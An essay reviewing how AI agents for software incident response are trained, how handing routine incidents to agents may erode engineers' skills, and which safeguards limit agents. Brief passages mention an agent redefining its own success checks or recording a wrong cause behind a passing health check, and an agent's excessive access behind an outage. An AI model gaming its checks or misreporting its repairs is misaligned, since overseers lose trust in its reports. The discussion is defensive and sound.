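Playbooks, graphs and runbooks change a model's input. A company could instead train the model itself on many investigations, which is a more plausible way to teach recognition skill. In imitation learning, the model learns to predict an expert's next step. In reinforcement learning, it tries its own steps and receives a reward when they turn out well.

Google has collected the most suitable material for agents to learn from. Its software arranges the chat messages, incident notes and typed commands from an incident into an ordered "human trajectory", which includes the actions responders took, the tools they used and some of the hypotheses they considered. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google uses these trajectories for its agents' learning and for reinforcement.

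To judge whether an agent is improving, Google needs to know the right answer for each incident. It grades its labels by how far it trusts them:

- Software assigns bronze labels using rules of thumb.
- It also generates silver labels, but Google checks their reliability against labels that people have confirmed.
- Human experts verify gold labels.

Gold labels take a lot of work to produce, so Google collects some of them during the incident. When an engineer declares that the harm has stopped, the system suggests which mitigations the engineer used. The engineer accepts, corrects or rejects each suggestion. Google then tests its agents on recent incidents every night. An agent that recommends a rollback gets credit only if it names the exact program and version.

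These labels record what the engineer did, but not why, or whether something else would have worked better. An agent that reproduces the label perfectly may repeat the engineer's mistake. An engineer at the end of a long incident may also accept a suggested answer without reading it closely.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that training models on Google's own tools and common failures significantly improves their accuracy, but they give no figures and don't report how much the human trajectories contribute.

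*A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) trains models through imitation and reinforcement learning on investigations ranked by how accurately they traced a fault from its cause to its symptoms. These investigations appear to be an agent's own, so the method teaches an agent to repeat its best work rather than passing on an experienced responder's skill. *ORACL* (2026), which concerns software that adjusts computing capacity, rewards a model for naming the right component and root cause and penalizes it for guessing too much.

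Two papers come closer to using human experience. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026) describes an operations agent whose training data was 80% incident logs and 20% general documentation. *TeleDoCTR* (2026) uses models trained on real telecommunications troubleshooting data. But an incident record doesn't necessarily show how someone investigated the incident. Of all these projects, only Google's describes reconstructing responders' searches step by step so that agents can learn from them.

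It may be easier to let agents practice than to have them imitate responders. Clark and colleagues plan to turn SREGym, their benchmark of artificial failures, into an environment where agents can train by trial and error. An agent could attempt thousands of investigations there, more than any on-call engineer has time for, but it would still learn only about faults that the designers had thought of.

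### How postmortems can teach the answer without the search

In an invented example, a payroll company's file transfers to its bank sometimes slow down, and the alert looks the same each time. In 60% of cases, the connection to the bank has stalled and an engineer needs to reset it. In the other 40%, a bad release is the cause and the engineer needs to roll it back. Either repair takes ten minutes, and choosing the wrong one adds 40 minutes. A five-minute check shows which cause is present.

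| Actual cause | Reset the connection at once | Roll back at once | Check, then repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stalled connection (60% of cases) | 10 min | 50 min | 15 min |
| Bad release (40% of cases) | 50 min | 10 min | 15 min |
| Average when the cause is unknown | 26 min | 34 min | 15 min |

An engineer who has just received the alert doesn't know the cause, so they should check first. Checking first takes 15 minutes, whereas resetting the connection immediately takes 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 minutes on average.

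Whoever writes the postmortem, however, already knows the cause. For a stalled connection, the ideal response was to reset it immediately, and for a bad release it was to roll back immediately. In both cases, the check looks like a waste of five minutes. If a model is trained on the ideal action from each postmortem, none of its examples will show checking as the best action, however many postmortems are included. It will probably learn to reset the connection as soon as the alert arrives, without checking anything, because that was the most common answer and is right 60% of the time.

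*Gather or Act?* (2026) studies this problem in systems where software controls physical equipment. It finds that training labels give almost no value to investigation when researchers assume that the true cause is known. The paper proposes averaging instead over all the causes that the responder could not yet tell apart, as in the bottom row of the table.

The damage depends on what the model learns to predict. If it learns how long each option takes, and not just which was best, its training data will include some resets that took ten minutes and others that took 50. With enough incidents, its estimates will approach the averages. *Gather or Act?* shows that these hindsight labels are correct on average but vary more than necessary. With the amount of data in its experiments, models trained on such labels still made worse decisions when the cause was most uncertain. The extra variation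 could explain this, although the experiments don't isolate its effect.

Diviner reduces the same problem by controlling what the agent sees. For its replays, Meta withholds the postmortem and the agreed cause, and uses the alert and tool responses from the time of the incident. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a full incident report can reveal the answer and bias an agent towards an earlier cause. A company that wanted to train a model could take the same precautions, but it would still need to know which other causes seemed possible when the alert arrived, and many records don't include them.

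### What the records leave out

Responders write tickets to get an incident resolved and postmortems to explain it, and neither purpose requires them to describe the whole search. An engineer who suspects the network, looks at one graph and drops the idea within ten seconds will rarely mention it. Yet quickly ruling things out is a large part of what veterans do well. Allspaw needed interviews as well as chat logs to reconstruct the ideas that the Etsy engineers had considered.

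GraphMind's developers measured a small part of this loss. They asked experts to mark every problem and action in 30 tickets, and found that the software had extracted 90% of them. The largest group of errors, 38%, involved actions the engineers had implied but not stated. Another 21% involved references to documents or earlier incidents that the software couldn't follow. The test can't count steps that left no trace in the ticket.

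Some of the most important exchanges happen outside the official channel. Responders use the private channels that Maguire described, and a phone call between two engineers may leave no record except the decision it produced. In the official channel, the team would suddenly change direction for no apparent reason, and a model trained on that channel might learn to copy the change without the argument that justified it.

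Companies also delete detailed telemetry after a while because it is expensive to store. In GraphMind's field study, 35% of the failures happened because the agent searched for data that had already expired. Without that data, a model in training can't connect what an expert saw with what the expert did next. For example, the ticket may say that an engineer "noticed the odd shape of the graph" when the graph no longer exists.

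Near misses are absent for a different reason. When an engineer spots a dangerous setting before a release, or decides that a strange pattern is harmless and goes back to sleep, there is usually no incident to record. Incident records therefore have the same gap as the nurses' stories about sick babies, and a model that learns only from them could easily wake people too often. The company would also have to save records of some ordinary days and of the alerts that engineers looked at and dismissed.

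Watching responders could fill some of these gaps. A company can log which dashboards an engineer opens, in what order and for how long, and it can save the data behind each graph. That would record the ten-second look at the network, but somebody would still have to ask what the engineer expected to see there. A model trained on many such searches might infer some of the reasons, as GPT-4o apparently did when it learned from expert tutors' replies. None of the work described here has tested this with incident responders.

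Agents leave much better records than people do. Diviner saves its queries, their results, the hypotheses it abandoned and the versions of the skills it used. As agents take on more investigations, companies will have plenty of complete trajectories to train on, but most will show how an agent searches. If a company wants its models to learn from its veterans, it needs to record them while they still handle enough incidents to demonstrate their skills.

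## What happens to human skill when agents handle the routine incidents?

As agents take on more incidents, they tend to start with familiar failures, such as full disks, and leave the harder ones to people. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how this division of work affects people. She was writing about operators in automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

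### Why easy cases matter for hard ones

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator has to monitor the automation, and take over or call someone more experienced when it isn't working.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator who moves a process to a new level makes a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. Diagnosis suffers too, because people build knowledge by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they recall it more easily when they use it often. Yet the operator usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.

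Watching is a poor substitute for practice, and people are bad at watching. Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. If the computer decides faster than a person and considers more factors, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

Suppose six engineers share 120 incidents a year, 12 of them hard. On average, each engineer handles 18 easy incidents and two hard ones. If an agent takes over all the easy ones, each engineer still gets two hard incidents a year, but has nothing simpler to practise on during the six months or so between them.

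This matters only if easy incidents prepare people for hard ones, and they may not. Bainbridge notes that learning to recognise known faults isn't enough to prepare people for unknown ones. Clearing a full disk for the thirtieth time probably adds little to anyone's ability to diagnose a failure like Etsy's. But engineers also learn from routine incidents what normal graphs look like, where the logs are and which colleague understands the billing system, all of which they need in a hard incident.

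Bainbridge describes three losses. Skilled operators can get rusty. Later operators may never become skilled, and she reports a concern that the automated plants of 1983 depended on people who had once run them by hand. Finally, an operator who suddenly takes over has no up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In a software team, several people share this picture, which includes how the system's parts fit together, and any release can change that.

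### Do skilled people get rusty?

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of 27.6 years' experience, at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It ran only on some days, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

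Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

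The software may not explain the whole fall. On days when it was running, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, also below the old rate. Either they had become less careful even with its help, or something else had changed. Their workload had nearly doubled, from 795 procedures to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres were taking more patients from the waiting list. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so it can't show whether they were rushing.

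Doctors with decades of experience are also unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and concentrated less without it. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is unavailable or wrong.

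Later studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 13 doctors in Norway found a polyp at least 5 mm across. It covered 5,013 procedures from before they had such software, while they used it and after they stopped. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

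| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After they stopped using it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after using the software than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell during a period when they were still using the software on other days.

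A Japanese study counts against this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years. Half of the centre's examination rooms had the software throughout, and detection did not decline in the other rooms.

Neither study rules out a loss of skill. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are uncertain enough to allow a fall to about 23%, and ordinary improvement over three years could have hidden some deskilling in Japan. In a reply to their critics, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating. Together, the three studies provide little support for a large, lasting decline in this skill.

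But these doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves, whereas an agent that resolves an incident alone takes over the whole task. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a closer case in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. An IT services company had used software to automate accounting for fixed assets, which are long-term possessions such as buildings and equipment, but managers later decided to stop using it. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, the accountants couldn't do the task without the software, which caused major problems for clients.

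In a 2018 paper on the case, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this latent deskilling because the loss became apparent only once the software had gone. According to the 2023 paper, it can build up as people rely more on automation and they and their company become complacent. They pay less attention to what the software is doing, to maintaining their own competence and to checking the results. Workers and managers may not notice the erosion.

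One company can't show how often this happens. Some accountants may also have joined after the software arrived and never learned the task, so part of the problem may have been that the company didn't train newcomers to do it.

Pilots are a common example of experts who lose skills through lack of practice. Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, *Flying the needles*, as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Responders don't need manual dexterity, so for them it would be more useful to know whether pilots also get worse at working out where they are or what has failed. We can't infer that from a finding about manual skill.

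### Do newcomers still learn?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects people learning something new. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a programming library none of them had used before. Half also had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and did not finish significantly faster. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap. The groups differed most on debugging questions, which test the skill closest to diagnosing an incident. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

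How people used the assistant seems to matter. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who kept asking it to check or fix their code averaged 24%. Seven others who asked it only about concepts and resolved their own errors averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those seven may have been better learners to begin with.

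The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would know after a year on the job. The assistant only answered questions, and Shen and Tamkin expect an agent to harm skills more because people who use one don't have to think as hard about what to ask. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so the study is about learning a new tool rather than being new to the profession. It is therefore also relevant to veteran on-call engineers, who have to learn each new service.

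Other studies of learning have had conflicting results. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help did worse once they no longer had it. But in a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that those who had trained with detection software later performed better than those who had trained without it.

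*From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) comes closest to studying the work of a new on-call engineer. The researchers interviewed five senior engineers about situations that call for tacit knowledge, turned the answers into possible tasks and asked the seniors to rate them. The top-rated task was to debug a web application. The researchers hid its error messages because one of the seniors had described a silent fault in production.

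Ten junior engineers, each with no more than a year of full-time experience, then had 30 minutes to do the task with Cursor, a coding tool whose agent can change the program itself. Five other seniors reviewed the juniors' code and their instructions to the AI. All 20 engineers also described how they use AI at work.

On familiar work, juniors and seniors both gave the AI small, specific tasks. On unfamiliar work, juniors often relied on it too much, or tried to correct its mistakes with little intuition to guide them. Seniors used it for ideas or minor tasks and drew on instincts they had developed before AI. The seniors associated professional growth with trial and error and strong mental models. Some juniors felt like impostors or felt they had accomplished little.

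These findings fit Bainbridge's concern about later generations, but they don't show that AI is responsible. Juniors also had less intuition than seniors before AI, and the study included no juniors working without AI. Nor did it follow anyone over time, so the ten juniors may still become as capable as the people who reviewed them.

Elizabeth (2026) applies the same concern to incidents in *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, a newsletter article from the monitoring company SigNoz. Elizabeth asks where engineers will develop their intuition if agents resolve every known problem and people see only new and complicated outages. The article's term for this failure to develop intuition is "never-skilling".

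Palcuie, for example, can tell Anthropic's broken cache from a real rise in demand because he has seen the cache break many times. A newcomer would need to see both kinds of incident to learn the difference. If an agent adds servers whenever demand rises, the newcomer will rarely handle a real rise and will have little to compare the broken cache with.

### Does the team's picture of the system go out of date?

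An engineer can be in good practice and still be unprepared to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this as the "out-of-the-loop" problem. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, then observed how people coped when the system failed. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide. How much awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working out what was happening to passively receiving information.

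If this also holds for incidents, an engineer who has approved each of an agent's plans should find it easier to take over than one the agent wakes after it has worked alone. The difference may be small if the engineer approves plans without thinking about them. A good handover record would help in both cases, but reading one is also fairly passive.

Software teams have little time to catch up. Industrial operators took 15 minutes or more to get a feel for the process, which is longer than a service can be down in a quarter and still meet a 99.99% availability target.

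The team's understanding of the system goes out of date more slowly. Engineers often correct it during incidents, when they come across dependencies they didn't know about. When an agent finds such a dependency and works around it, it may record the discovery in its notes, but the engineers won't know about it until they read the notes. An agent that can change settings also makes the engineers' understanding less accurate each time it repairs something.

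A team's shared knowledge may suffer in the same way. Responders learn who understands which service, and whose judgement to trust, partly by working on incidents together. If agents handle the routine ones, two engineers might first work together during a major outage. This is an inference from how teams cooperate, and none of these studies tested it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues come closest, because they found complacency in the organisation as well as in individual accountants.

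### How well does the evidence apply to incident responders?

None of these studies measured whether incident responders lose their skills. Elizabeth argues that they do, but the article's only evidence is from medicine and aviation, plus the author's own feeling of getting rusty. Skill loss among responders is therefore inferred from other kinds of work, some much more like incident response than others.

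| Evidence | How well it carries over | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge on industrial plants | Well, as an argument | People step in when automation fails, as responders do, but the paper doesn't measure the loss |
| Endsley and Kiris on navigation | Fairly well, for handovers | People had to take over from a failed system, but only in one task |
| Shen and Tamkin on programming | Partly, for learning a new system | Debugging is similar to diagnosis, but the study lasted about an hour |
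| Feng and colleagues on junior engineers | Partly, for newcomers | The task was realistic, but nobody did it without AI |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues on accounting | Partly, for experienced staff | The software did the whole task, but accounting rules are more stable than software systems |
| Budzyń and colleagues on colonoscopy | Poorly | Doctors repeated one visual task many times and never stopped doing it |
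| Haslbeck and Hoermann on flying | Poorly | The finding concerns manual control |

Serious incidents are rare, which could make the loss of skill worse than in medicine. The 19 Polish doctors averaged about 73 colonoscopies each in the three months after the software was introduced, while an on-call engineer may see only a few severe outages a year. Responders therefore depend more on minor incidents to stay in practice, and agents take those incidents. But engineers who never had much practice with severe outages have less of that skill to lose.

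Incidents also vary more than accounting tasks do. An accountant who forgets a fixed procedure can no longer do the job, but new failures have no fixed procedure, so it matters more that responders keep general habits, such as looking for evidence against their first idea. Engineers can also practise these habits when they debug their own code, as long as they don't hand that work to an agent too.

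Software systems keep changing, so a responder's knowledge becomes less useful even if the responder forgets nothing. An engineer who returns to on-call work after a year may remember perfectly how a service used to behave, but the service may have changed since. Outdated knowledge could well be the first of the three losses to cause trouble, though it also has the least evidence behind it.

Companies may not notice these losses in the data they already collect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use show people applying the skills they have, but show much less about whether they are gaining new ones. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, Yao (2026) notes that someone who uses AI instead of practising can produce the same work as someone who uses it to practise better. Similarly, an engineer who understands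 an agent's diagnosis and one who merely approves it will have the same time to mitigation, as long as the agent is right.

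## Should the knowledge stay in people, move into systems, or be made unnecessary?

A company that wants to prevent these losses can give its engineers regular practice with real or simulated incidents. It can also have them design and check the agents, or change its systems so that repairs require less expertise. Most companies will do some of each. But all three take up the same engineers' time, and people in the field disagree about how much hands-on skill is worth preserving.

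### Keep people in practice

Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter in the company's book on reliability engineering, warns against giving engineers too few incidents. Engineers who spend long periods away from live systems can become overconfident or underconfident, and they discover gaps in their knowledge only when something breaks. The chapter recommends keeping teams small enough for every engineer to be on call at least once or twice a quarter. With week-long shifts and two people on call at a time, a 13-week quarter has 26 places, so a team can have at most 26 engineers.

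This rule assumes that an engineer handles some incidents on each shift. If an agent resolves every alert that week, the engineer has been on call without getting any practice. The company would have to count incidents handled instead of weeks served.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices pick up experts' tacit knowledge by working alongside them. In the model, automation that lets experts manage without novices can stop this knowledge from being passed on. An agent that takes over routine incidents could have the same effect on an on-call team.

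Drills can replace some of the lost practice. In Google's "Wheel of Misfortune" exercises, engineers role-play an outage. The company also breaks live systems on purpose in its annual Disaster Recovery Testing event, DiRT. Communications of the ACM's *Weathering the Unexpected* describes one of the early events, a simulated earthquake near Google's headquarters in California. The organisers shut down a data centre and disconnected the headquarters. Some teams had moved their services to their own workstations, which were cut off too. The outage also broke the login systems in ways few people had anticipated, and most teams couldn't get into their workstations.

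DiRT's organisers stop key experts and leaders from taking part, which quickly reveals what only those people know. During a simulated power cut, a data centre needed diesel for its generators, and the usual approvers were unavailable. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but nobody on site knew where it was, so they found an employee willing to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

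The clearest measured effect of these drills was on how many people could find another document, the emergency communications plan. In the first drill, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and Google learned that the conference line could hold only 40. People had evidently learned where to look, but that is much easier to teach than diagnosis.

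The Brazilian bank Bradesco reports a larger effect. It cut its average time to detect incidents by 73% after deliberately introducing faults in production and running team exercises, according to USENIX's *SREcon26 Americas Conference Program* (2026). The bank also found ten hidden vulnerabilities and added five metrics, so better monitoring could account for much of the improvement. *From Lemons to Peaches* (2023) recommends similar experiments for security teams and says they build "muscle memory" for real attacks. That is plausible, but neither Google's figures nor Bradesco's show that practice makes people better at diagnosing a failure they haven't seen before.

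Drills are also expensive. DiRT occupies hundreds of people for several days, and it has caused accidental outages and lost revenue. A company could save money by reserving some real incidents for people to practice on, but customers would then have degraded service for longer. Suppose an agent repairs a routine fault in 10 minutes and an engineer takes 40. Reserving 20 such incidents a year for engineers would add 20 × 30 minutes, or ten hours, of degraded service. The company could limit the harm by choosing faults that affect few customers and letting the agent step in after a set time.

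Simulated incidents avoid this harm. At a USENIX workshop, experts from four companies discussed a simulated incident, using its chat transcripts and videos of the responders. Such recordings could also help agents learn, since they capture much that ordinary tickets omit.

### Move people up a level

In more recent advice from Google, by contrast, Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that trying to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". They want engineers to set limits on what agents can do, curate the data used to test them and oversee their behaviour.

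Their main argument is about scale. Google is preparing for AI to produce at least four times as many code changes, and people who tried to read every line would tire and start approving changes without looking. Papapanagiotou and colleagues would rather have engineers review the design and its safety constraints before an AI system writes the code. A USENIX article similarly describes using reliability engineers to absorb operational drudgery as "training wheels" that the profession should hurry to remove. But at SREcon26, Andrew Hatch of Cisco ThousandEyes warned that AI could turn skilled engineers into "mindless prompt operators".

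Google's claim concerns only low-level repairs. An engineer who has forgotten the commands for moving traffic may still know when to move it, and Google expects people to keep handling new and complex problems. But if Bainbridge is right, engineers develop that sense of timing partly by doing the repairs themselves.

Someone with little incident experience could check part of a gold label, the human-verified answer that Google uses to test its agents. Records show whether someone rolled back a particular version at 2:10 and whether errors fell at 2:12. It is harder to tell whether the rollback caused the drop. Suppose an agent adds servers at 9:00 p.m. and the alert clears ten minutes later. An experienced reviewer might know that traffic always drops at that hour, but an inexperienced one could easily approve the label and credit the agent with a repair that did nothing. At present, Google's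 gold labels come partly from the engineers who have just handled the incident, so Google hasn't really had to find out whether inexperienced reviewers could check them.

Guardrails (the limits on what an agent may do) raise a similar problem. An engineer can set a capacity limit from load tests without ever having been on call. But someone has to recognise a danger before anyone can write a rule about it. At Priya's payroll company, a rollback would have sent every unconfirmed payment file to the bank again. A careful reader of the code might have noticed this, but Priya already knew. Whoever writes a guardrail therefore doesn't need incident experience, as long as people who have it pass on what they know.

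Google's emergency controls also rely on experienced people. During a catastrophic outage, engineers can use a "red button" to pause all agent actions or make agents ask for approval again. Engineers need good judgement to review those requests, and if they pause the agents instead, they may have to carry out the repairs themselves with less practice than their predecessors had.

No study cited here compares reviewers with and without incident experience. A company could make this comparison with little effort by planting wrong labels among a few hundred old incidents and counting how many of the errors each group catches.

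### Make less judgement necessary

The best argument for putting effort into the systems instead of the people or the agents is that nobody can forget a judgement, or get it wrong, if nobody has to make it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues take a strong version of this position, requiring that no tool be able to take down production on its own, whether a person or an agent calls it.

They also require every tool an agent uses to offer a dry run, which predicts an action's effects before anything changes. Automatic circuit breakers stop an agent that is stuck in a loop. Agents get their own identities and receive access only when they need it, which would address the excessive access that Amazon blamed for its outage in China. Each of these safeguards makes one judgement unnecessary but still depends on another.

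| Safeguard | What responders no longer have to judge | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Which machines a command would change | Whether anyone depends on those machines today |
| Reversible action | Whether a change will work the first time | What to do about payments or messages already sent |
| Rate limit | How fast it is normally safe to act | When an emergency justifies going faster |
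| Capacity check | Whether other servers can take the load | Whom to cut off if they can't |
| Simpler system | How the removed parts would have interacted | Which features are worth losing for simplicity |

Suppose a company has two regions that can each handle 100,000 customers, and 130,000 are online when one region fails. A capacity check will show that the other region can't handle 30,000 of them, but not whether to disconnect free users, delay everybody's reports or turn away one large client. Managers can rank these options in advance, when they have time to argue about them, but a deadline on the day may make that ranking wrong.

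Guardrails can also fail. In October 2021, Facebook disappeared from the internet after a dangerous command got past an audit tool that should have stopped it. Communications of the ACM traces the outage to a bug in the tool. Facebook's name servers, which direct users to its sites, were still running, but they couldn't reach the data centres, so they automatically withdrew the routes that the rest of the internet used to find them.

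Checks on single actions may miss dangers that arise only when actions combine. Todd Porter of Meta and Aleksey Charapko of the University of New Hampshire described such failures at SREcon26. When one system recovers, it can trigger recovery work in the next. Even if each repair looks safe by itself, the load can grow at each step until it overwhelms systems that had already recovered.

Some actions are also becoming harder to reverse. If a team has made 40 changes since the last version that worked, rolling back one bad change also removes the other 39, perhaps including a security patch. Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose replacing rollbacks with feature flags, which can each turn off one piece of code, and with repairs written by AI. Flags make single changes reversible, but ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations of settings, and nobody will have tested them all. A company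 that adds safeguards this way may make its system safer on ordinary days but harder to understand during an incident.

### Who will find out how the system works now?

Whichever approach a company takes, somebody has to keep learning how its systems fail. Engineers have learned this by investigating incidents, and agents have learned it from the engineers' records. As agents take over this work, they will write more of the records themselves while the systems continue to change.

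In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) studies what happens to knowledge under similar conditions. Le invented 2,000 people and gave each a home in one of 50 cities. A small language model learned where they lived from a set of sentences. Le then trained a series of successors, each on a mixture of fresh sentences and sentences written by the previous model. Between generations, some of the people moved.

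Models that built on their predecessor's weights and trained on 30% fresh text gave the right city for 65% of people when nobody moved. When 40% moved each time, they were right for only 28%, and for another 21% they named a city where the person used to live. Models trained entirely on fresh text stayed at about 53% however often people moved. Inherited knowledge therefore helped when the world was stable but hurt when it changed fast. The models were tiny by current standards and home cities are much simpler than incidents, but a remediation agent's notes about last year's architecture could mislead it in the same way.

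Le also asks who will supply the fresh text if people can consult the model instead of finding things out. In Le's equations, c is the cost of finding out as a share of what a right answer is worth. While the model's accuracy is above 1 − c, people do better by asking it, so fewer of them find things out and accuracy falls until it reaches 1 − c. If c is 0.3, accuracy settles at 70%. If c is the same for everyone, people end up no better off than they were before the model existed.

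*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI agents can erode shared knowledge. In the model, a person who works on a problem learns about their own case and adds a little to what everybody knows. An accurate agent gives them the answer for their own case, so they make less effort and shared knowledge shrinks. If people cut their effort sharply enough and the agent is accurate enough, shared knowledge eventually vanishes. AI-generated data softens this outcome but doesn't prevent it unless the data can fully replace human effort.

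Kallel (2026) replies in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that a collapse isn't guaranteed and that better pooling of validated human knowledge would help. Kallel still cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The effect in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model arises because people have no reason to care what their effort teaches others. Companies have an advantage here because they can pay an engineer to investigate an incident for the benefit of the whole team.

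### A small model of the supply

How much investigation is enough can be worked out roughly with a simpler equation. Let K be the number of true, useful facts that a company's people and agents together know about how its systems fail. Then

Kₜ₊₁ = (1 − d)Kₜ + pH + aA

Each month, a share d of the stock of K facts goes out of date. In the same month, people investigate H incidents and learn p lasting facts from each, while agents investigate A incidents and learn a facts from each. The stock holds steady when pH + aA = dK and shrinks when pH + aA is less than dK. In the long run, it approaches (pH + aA)/d.

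All the numbers here are invented. The company starts with 1,000 facts, and 3% of them go out of date each month. It has ten incidents a month, and people learn three facts from each one they investigate.

| Who investigates | New facts per month | After 1 year | After 2 years | Long run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People, all ten | 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People two, agents eight, agents learn nothing lasting | 6 | 755 | 585 | 200 |
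| People two, agents eight, agents learn one fact each time | 14 | 837 | 723 | 467 |
| People two, agents eight, agents learn four facts each time | 38 | 1,082 | 1,138 | 1,267 |

When agents handle eight of the ten incidents, the company keeps its knowledge only if the agents learn as much from each incident as people did. If the agents learn nothing, the knowledge declines slowly at first. After a year the company still has three-quarters of it, so managers might well conclude that the change had done no harm.

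In the equation, people learn the same amount from every incident, which probably exaggerates the loss. Suppose they learn one fact from each of the eight routine incidents and eleven from each of the two hard ones, for the same total of 30. If people keep handling the hard ones, they still gain 22 facts a month, and the stock settles at about 733 even if the agents learn nothing.

Faster change could shrink the stock of knowledge more than automating the incidents would. If AI-written code doubled the share of facts that go out of date each month to 6%, the stock would fall towards 500 even if people investigated all ten incidents. To prevent that, the company would need twice as many lessons, which might come from additional incidents caused by the extra code.

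### Could agents learn faster than people?

An agent may learn much more from incidents than the table's pessimistic rows imply. It can take part in every incident at a company and keep investigating after the repair, when a person would stop to rest. Le's models deteriorated because they copied older text, but an agent that reads a running system's settings collects new facts, as an engineer would.

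*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this can happen. Its agent can rewrite the software around its own language model, including its tools and how it selects information. The agent practised on 21 simulated incidents with feedback, then diagnosed 20 new ones from the same families of faults. Its median diagnosis time was 35% shorter than that of the same starting agent without the ability to rewrite itself, and its diagnoses were about as accurate as before. As with Li and colleagues' playbooks, the agent got faster at familiar problems, which doesn't establish that it would learn to solve unfamiliar ones.

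Agents have to investigate incidents before they can replace the knowledge that people used to supply. An agent that restarts a service and stops when the alert clears has learned almost nothing. A company could require it to find the cause afterwards, even though the answer no longer helps customers.

The agent also needs a reliable way to find out whether it was right. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) identifies the quality of this feedback as the main factor in whether an agent can repair its own mistakes. In Li and colleagues' system, a separate agent writes the basic health checks, so the repairing agent can't redefine success. However, a restart and a genuine repair can both pass a health check, so the agent may record the wrong cause even when the service has recovered.

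*AOI* (2026), which trains agents to diagnose cloud systems, notes that a model gains little from practicing tasks it can already do, but that its failed attempts can't serve directly as good examples. AOI therefore trains a model to correct the failed attempts, many of which are near misses where the agent found the faulty component but chose the wrong repair. When an agent fails in a real company, though, the correction usually comes from the engineer who takes over, so the agent depends most on skilled people in the incidents it could learn the most from.

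Outdated notes also have to be removed, and an agent could find them by retesting each note against the live system. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about rapid, company-wide updates. In its model, an AI system that pools people's knowledge and updates too quickly can't reliably improve learning, while systems trained on local or specialised data can. This favours separate notes for each service, with an owner who approves changes, as Meta's Diviner has.

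Even an agent that met all these conditions would learn mainly what it can observe. People or other systems would still have to tell it about contracts, deadlines and customers' plans.

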